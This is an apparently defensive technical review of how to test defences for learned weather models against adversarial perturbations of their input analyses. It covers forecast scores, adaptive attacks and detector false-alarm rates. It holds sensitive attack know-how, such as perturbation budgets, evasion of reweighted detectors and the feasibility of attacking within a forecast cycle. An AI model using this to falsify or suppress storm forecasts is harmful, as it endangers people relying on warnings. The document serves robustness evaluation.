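Nobody has yet tested a defence for a learned weather model thoroughly enough to show both how much it reduces forecast skill and which attacks it stops. A convincing test would run the model with and without the defence on the same untampered analyses, preferably over a full year, and then have an attacker who knows the defence try to beat it. Both parts are easy to get wrong, because a defence can score well on untampered data while erasing storms, and it can look secure only because the test attack was weak.

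### Scores for clean forecasts

The usual measure of forecast error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For forecast values *f_i* and true values *y_i*, it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i\,(f_i - y_i)^2}$$

The weights *a_i* add up to 1 and are proportional to the area each grid point represents, because the points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles. For an ensemble, forecasters usually calculate the RMSE of the mean, which ignores the spread. The CRPS, which AIFS-CRPS and FGN use in training, judges the whole range of forecasts. Its general form is

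$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(G(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here *G*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the value will be *z* or lower, and the second term is 1 if *z* is at least the true value *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both scores. With a single forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

A test should report both scores separately for each lead time, because defences can reduce skill at different points in the forecast. A cleaning step introduces its error at the start, so the loss may be clearest on day one. Adversarial training may damp growth, an effect that would build up over many steps and could be invisible until day five.

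### How blurring improves the average

Suppose ten grid points lie along a coast. The true wind is 40 m/s at one of them, where a storm arrives, and 10 m/s at the others. A model forecasts the storm at full strength but one point too far along the coast. A defence smooths this forecast by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which gives 20 m/s at three points, including the one where the storm arrives.

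The table compares these forecasts with a forecast of no storm and an ensemble of three sharp forecasts, each placing the storm at a different one of those three points. The last column compares the sum of squared differences between neighbouring points with its true value. This sum is a simple stand-in for energy at fine scales.

| Forecast | RMSE (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Highest wind (m/s) | Fine-scale energy |
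|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, one point off | 13.4 | 6.0 | 40 | 100% |
| Smoothed | 7.7 | 4.0 | 20 | 11% |
| No storm | 9.5 | 3.0 | 10 | 0% |
| Three sharp members | 7.7 (mean) | 2.0 | 40 in each | 100% in each |

Smoothing cuts the RMSE by over 40%, although the smoothed forecast would no longer trigger a hurricane warning. Even the forecast with no storm has a lower RMSE than the sharp one, which is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't. The ensemble mean is identical to the smoothed forecast, so the two have the same RMSE, but the ensemble's CRPS is half that of the smoothed forecast.

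Meteorologists normally calculate CRPS point by point, so shuffling the members' values separately at each place would not change the score, even if it left no coherent storm in any member. A test therefore also needs a power spectrum, which shows how much a forecast varies at each spatial scale. The spectrum should come from individual members, because averaging them removes fine detail even when every member is realistic.

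The noise experiments by Lehmann and colleagues show that error alone can mislead. Under their strongest noise, Pangu-Weather's error settled at a level similar to Aurora's, but Pangu-Weather's fields had already become unrealistic under weaker noise.

### Extremes need their own scores

Severe weather is so rare that a yearly average can hide the fact that a defence has made severe-weather forecasts worse. If severe weather occurs in 2% of forecasts, a defence that lowers the error by 1% on ordinary days and raises it by 30% on severe days still lowers the average error by about 0.4%, assuming the undefended model's errors are similar on both kinds of day.

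The obvious remedy is to score only the days on which an extreme happened, but this rewards a model that forecasts hurricanes all the time. One alternative is to count missed events and false warnings over all days. Another is to calculate the CRPS over all days but include only values above a threshold *u*, such as hurricane-force wind:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_u = \int_u^{\infty} \left(G(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

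This score penalises a forecast for giving too little probability to a real hurricane or too much to a hurricane on a calm day. A year of data may contain too few extremes at any one place for a reliable comparison, so a tester would have to pool data from many places or years.

### Success at every budget

The attack success rate at a single perturbation budget is a poor measure of a defence. Suppose a defence doubled the noise needed to produce a false wind extreme in GenCast from 0.08% to 0.16%. It would seem to stop most attacks if tested at 0.1%, but would seem almost useless at 0.25%. Plotting the success rate against the budget would show that the noise needed had doubled.

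The curve also helps expose a faulty attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on testing image classifiers, cites earlier work showing that a tester who uses a single budget can mistake a failed attack for robustness. The attack's success rate should reach 100% as the budget grows, because an attacker who can replace the whole analysis can insert a hurricane. If the curve levels off well below 100%, the attacker's search has probably failed.

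Imgrund and colleagues plotted the average change in the undefended GenCast's forecast for noise levels from 0.02% to 0.25%. A defender would learn more from the share of cities where the attack reached the extreme threshold, because a few very large changes can dominate an average.

They also tested a weaker attack, without their refinements to the step size and with only one noise level per forecast step. It changed the rain forecast only 18% as much as the full attack. A tester who had tried only the weaker attack might have concluded that GenCast's rain forecasts were fairly robust.

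Problems of this kind are common in image research. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets for misleading robustness claims, and offer a benchmark that ranks attack implementations. A widely used checklist from 2019, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes adapting the attack to the defence, using several different attacks and confirming that each attack's search has converged.

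The FABLE experiments show why a defense should be tested against several attacks. On the retrained FourCastNet, the older attack ALA brought the temperature forecast about five times closer to the target than FABLE did, but its average change to the input was more than twice as large. A tester who used only FABLE would therefore underestimate how precisely an attacker can control the forecast. If the tester used only ALA, attacks would seem easier to spot than they have to be.

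An attack's success also depends on its goal. In the Cyc-Attack study, Deng and colleagues tried to shift the forecast track of Hurricane Zeta, and succeeded at average distances of 180 and 240 km but failed at 480 and 755 km. In the 755 km case, the original track disappeared from the forecast. The attack counts as a failure because no cyclone appeared on the false track, but people in Zeta's path would have received no warning. Tests should therefore score hiding a real event separately from creating a false one.

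### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector can catch every attack by raising an alarm every time, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. The Cyc-Attack study approximately holds that rate constant by setting thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores for clean inputs. The FABLE study, by Deng and colleagues, instead reports recall, the share of attacks caught, and precision, the share of alarms raised by actual attacks.

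If a test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, a detector with recall *r* and precision *p* has a false-alarm rate of *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. On that assumption, the published figures for attacks by FABLE on temperature forecasts give:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 7% | 66% | 4% |
| Local Outlier Factor | 53% | 64% | 30% |
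| Isolation Forest | 95% | 65% | 51% |

Isolation Forest, which looks for inputs that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, appears to be by far the best of the three detectors, but it would flag about half of all untampered inputs, far too many for routine use. Deng and colleagues conclude that catching such attacks takes more sophisticated methods like Isolation Forest. They may be right, but to show it they would have to compare all three detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

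### Why the attacker must know the defence

The quantity a defender really wants to know is how often any successful perturbation exists. With an anomaly score *S* and an alarm threshold *t_α* set for a false-alarm rate *α*, this is

$$A(\varepsilon,\alpha) = \text{share of cases where some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ reaches the goal and } S(x+\delta)\le t_\alpha$$

An actual attack can only give a lower bound on *A*, because a better search might succeed where it failed. If the search does not account for the defence, the bound can be far below the true value.

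Many different perturbations may produce the same false forecast, and a search that ignores the detector finds one of them more or less arbitrarily. Even if the detector flags that one, another equally effective perturbation may score lower. The reweighted Cyc-Attack detector has passed only the easier test, on new cases of an attack that did not try to lower the detector's score.

Reweighting could even help an attacker who knows the weights. The weight of a variable that did least to reveal the original attack can drop from 1/11 to 1/22, so changes to that variable would raise the score half as much. Whether an attacker could produce a false track mainly through such variables is unknown.

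When a defence adds fresh random noise, the model responds slightly differently each time. An attack computed for one noise sample may fail on the next, even if another perturbation would work for most samples. Evaluators must therefore let the attacker account for the whole range of random outcomes, as the GenCast attack did for the model's internal noise.

**Cleaning.** A cleaning step may remove an attack designed for the model alone but still let other perturbations through. Some cleaning steps also hide the gradient that an attacker's search relies on, an effect called gradient masking. For example, a crude cleaner might round every temperature to the nearest degree. Tiny changes to the input almost never change its output, so the gradient is zero and a standard search fails, which makes the cleaner look effective. But raising a temperature from 14.45 to 14.55 °C changes the cleaned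 value from 14 to 15 °C, making the perturbation ten times larger.

### The record of image classifiers

Defences of image classifiers have repeatedly failed for these reasons. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking. Using attacks that accounted for the masking, the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

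Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed thirteen newer defences. The developers of these defences knew they had to test against adaptive attackers, but the attacks they tried were too weak or did not fit the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had to design a separate attack for each defence, which suggests that no standard set of attacks can replace designing one for the defence being tested.

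Diffusion purification is a more recent case and is directly relevant to cleaning an analysis. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount how robustness estimates for the original method, DiffPure, fell as testing improved. Its developers reported that a classifier of small photographs still labelled 71% of attacked images correctly. Two later groups estimated 46% to 47%, and a third estimated 17% after controlling for randomness.

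Liu and Wei ran a similar comparison. When each cleaning used fresh random numbers, accuracy was 71.9% under a basic attack and 59.3% under one that averaged over the randomness. When the attack and the test used the same random numbers, accuracy fell to 23.7%. They regard only this last figure as genuine robustness and attribute the additional accuracy to the difficulty of finding a good attack direction.

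That interpretation is somewhat harsh for a defender who can keep the random numbers secret, for whom the lowest figure is a worst case. But secrecy gives much less protection to a weather service that takes the mean or median of many randomly cleaned forecasts, because the result depends little on any particular set of random numbers. An attack that averages over the randomness targets almost exactly that system.

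Their measurements also raise a concern about clean skill. Cleaning moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64 in the study's units. A classifier can tolerate this if the object remains recognisable, but a weather model that starts from an analysis three times as far from the truth may well produce a worse forecast than it would have from the attacked analysis.

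Attacks that resemble natural data are even harder to remove. *TARO* tested smooth, broad changes to images, using an attack introduced in *DiffBreak*. Accuracy fell to 0% with two standard versions of diffusion cleaning but held up much better with TARO's own method. This fits the expectation that broad, weather-like perturbations would survive the cleaning of weather analyses.

Testing randomised defences properly is laborious. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion-based cleaner on 64 images that it had initially handled correctly, and estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 rounds. Some images may have failed by chance, since random cleaning occasionally spoils unattacked images too. A fair test would also clean unattacked inputs the same number of times and count how many fail.

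### The weather studies compared

None of the main studies of attacks on weather models meets all of these criteria, although most set out to demonstrate an attack rather than evaluate a defence. CLCRN, in the FABLE row, is a learned model trained on data for North America.

| Study and model | What the attacker changed | Budget | Defence tested | Clean skill with defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
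| Imgrund and colleagues, GenCast | All variables in both analyses | 0.25% of background error, averaging zero | Ideal variance test, by calculation | Not reported, nor the false-alarm rate | Partly |
| Arif and colleagues, FourCastNet | Surface temperature, or a patch over South America | No fixed cap, but penalties for extreme values and roughness | None | None to report | None |
| Deng and colleagues, FABLE on FourCastNet and CLCRN | One variable over 12 time steps | 2.5 standard deviations per value | Three anomaly detectors | Only error without a defence | No |
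| Deng and colleagues, Cyc-Attack on GraphCast | Wind, pressure, temperature and geopotential in both analyses | 3 standard deviations per value | Reconstruction detector, original and reweighted | No forecast scores; no false alarms on ten clean inputs | No |
| Ueyama and colleagues, GenCast | Temperature and wind in the later analysis | 0.07 in normalised units for the comparison attack | None | None to report | None |

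The budgets are not comparable, and FABLE's average change was far below its cap, so studies should report both the cap and the typical change.

The GenCast study comes closest to testing an adaptive attacker. Imgrund and colleagues looked for the least noise that would produce each extreme, which already works against the variance test. They estimated this minimum by interpolating between a handful of noise levels, so a better search might find an attack that needs less noise. Their attack is not adaptive against a detector that examines patterns or physical consistency.

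Every defence in the table is a detector, so these studies do not measure how much retraining a model or cleaning its input would reduce forecast accuracy. A first proper test could reuse most of the GenCast experiment and add forecast scores for a full year of clean analyses.

### What limits an attacker in practice

A test that gives the attacker full knowledge measures the worst case, but a real attacker faces obstacles that most attackers of image classifiers do not. For example, trial and error against a secret model is slow because a service issues only a few forecasts a day.

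The slow pace also makes random defences less vulnerable to repeated attempts, because a weather attacker cannot resubmit yesterday's analysis. *DiffBreak* criticises tests that clean each attacked image only once, because an attacker may be able to submit the image again. If a random defence stopped an attack 72% of the time and each attempt were independent, it would stop ten attempts in a row only about 4% of the time.

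Open weights remove most of the first obstacle, because an attacker can download the model and the ERA5 archive and test attacks on thousands of past storms without sending anything to a weather service. The attacks also need only modest computing power. Cyc-Attack took about nine minutes per case on one NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, so an attacker could compute a new perturbation within a six-hour forecast cycle.

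A service could publish its forecast model but keep its detector and alarm thresholds private. An attacker would have so few live attempts that they would struggle to learn what sets off the alarm, especially if the service never announces alarms. This is an advantage over an online image classifier. But secrecy alone is fragile, because an attacker could train a similar detector on the same public archive, and an employee or intruder could leak the real one.

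Open model weights are less helpful to an attacker in altering the initial conditions through observations. To rehearse this step accurately, the attacker would have to reproduce the service's data assimilation, including its quality control and the tens of millions of observations it receives each day. The attacker would also need to know how much influence the system gives the compromised instrument. They could not read this directly from past analyses, although someone inside a weather centre might know it.

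The attacker also has to compute the perturbation before the analyses are available, using a forecast of them that contains at least the background error. That forecast would be wrong by at least 14 times the size of the GenCast perturbation, or 400 times if the budget is read literally. The perturbation might still work, since the attack already works despite GenCast's internal randomness, but Imgrund and colleagues used the real analyses and so did not test this.

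A tester could settle this with little computation by calculating each perturbation on a 12- or 24-hour forecast and applying it to the analysis that followed. A harder test would start from falsified satellite readings, as suggested earlier for cleaning. Researchers should report both results alongside the worst case, because a defence that fails against an attacker with full control may still be adequate against one who controls a single instrument. But they should not credit the defence with protection that comes from the assimilation system, because some newer models forecast directly from observations without one.
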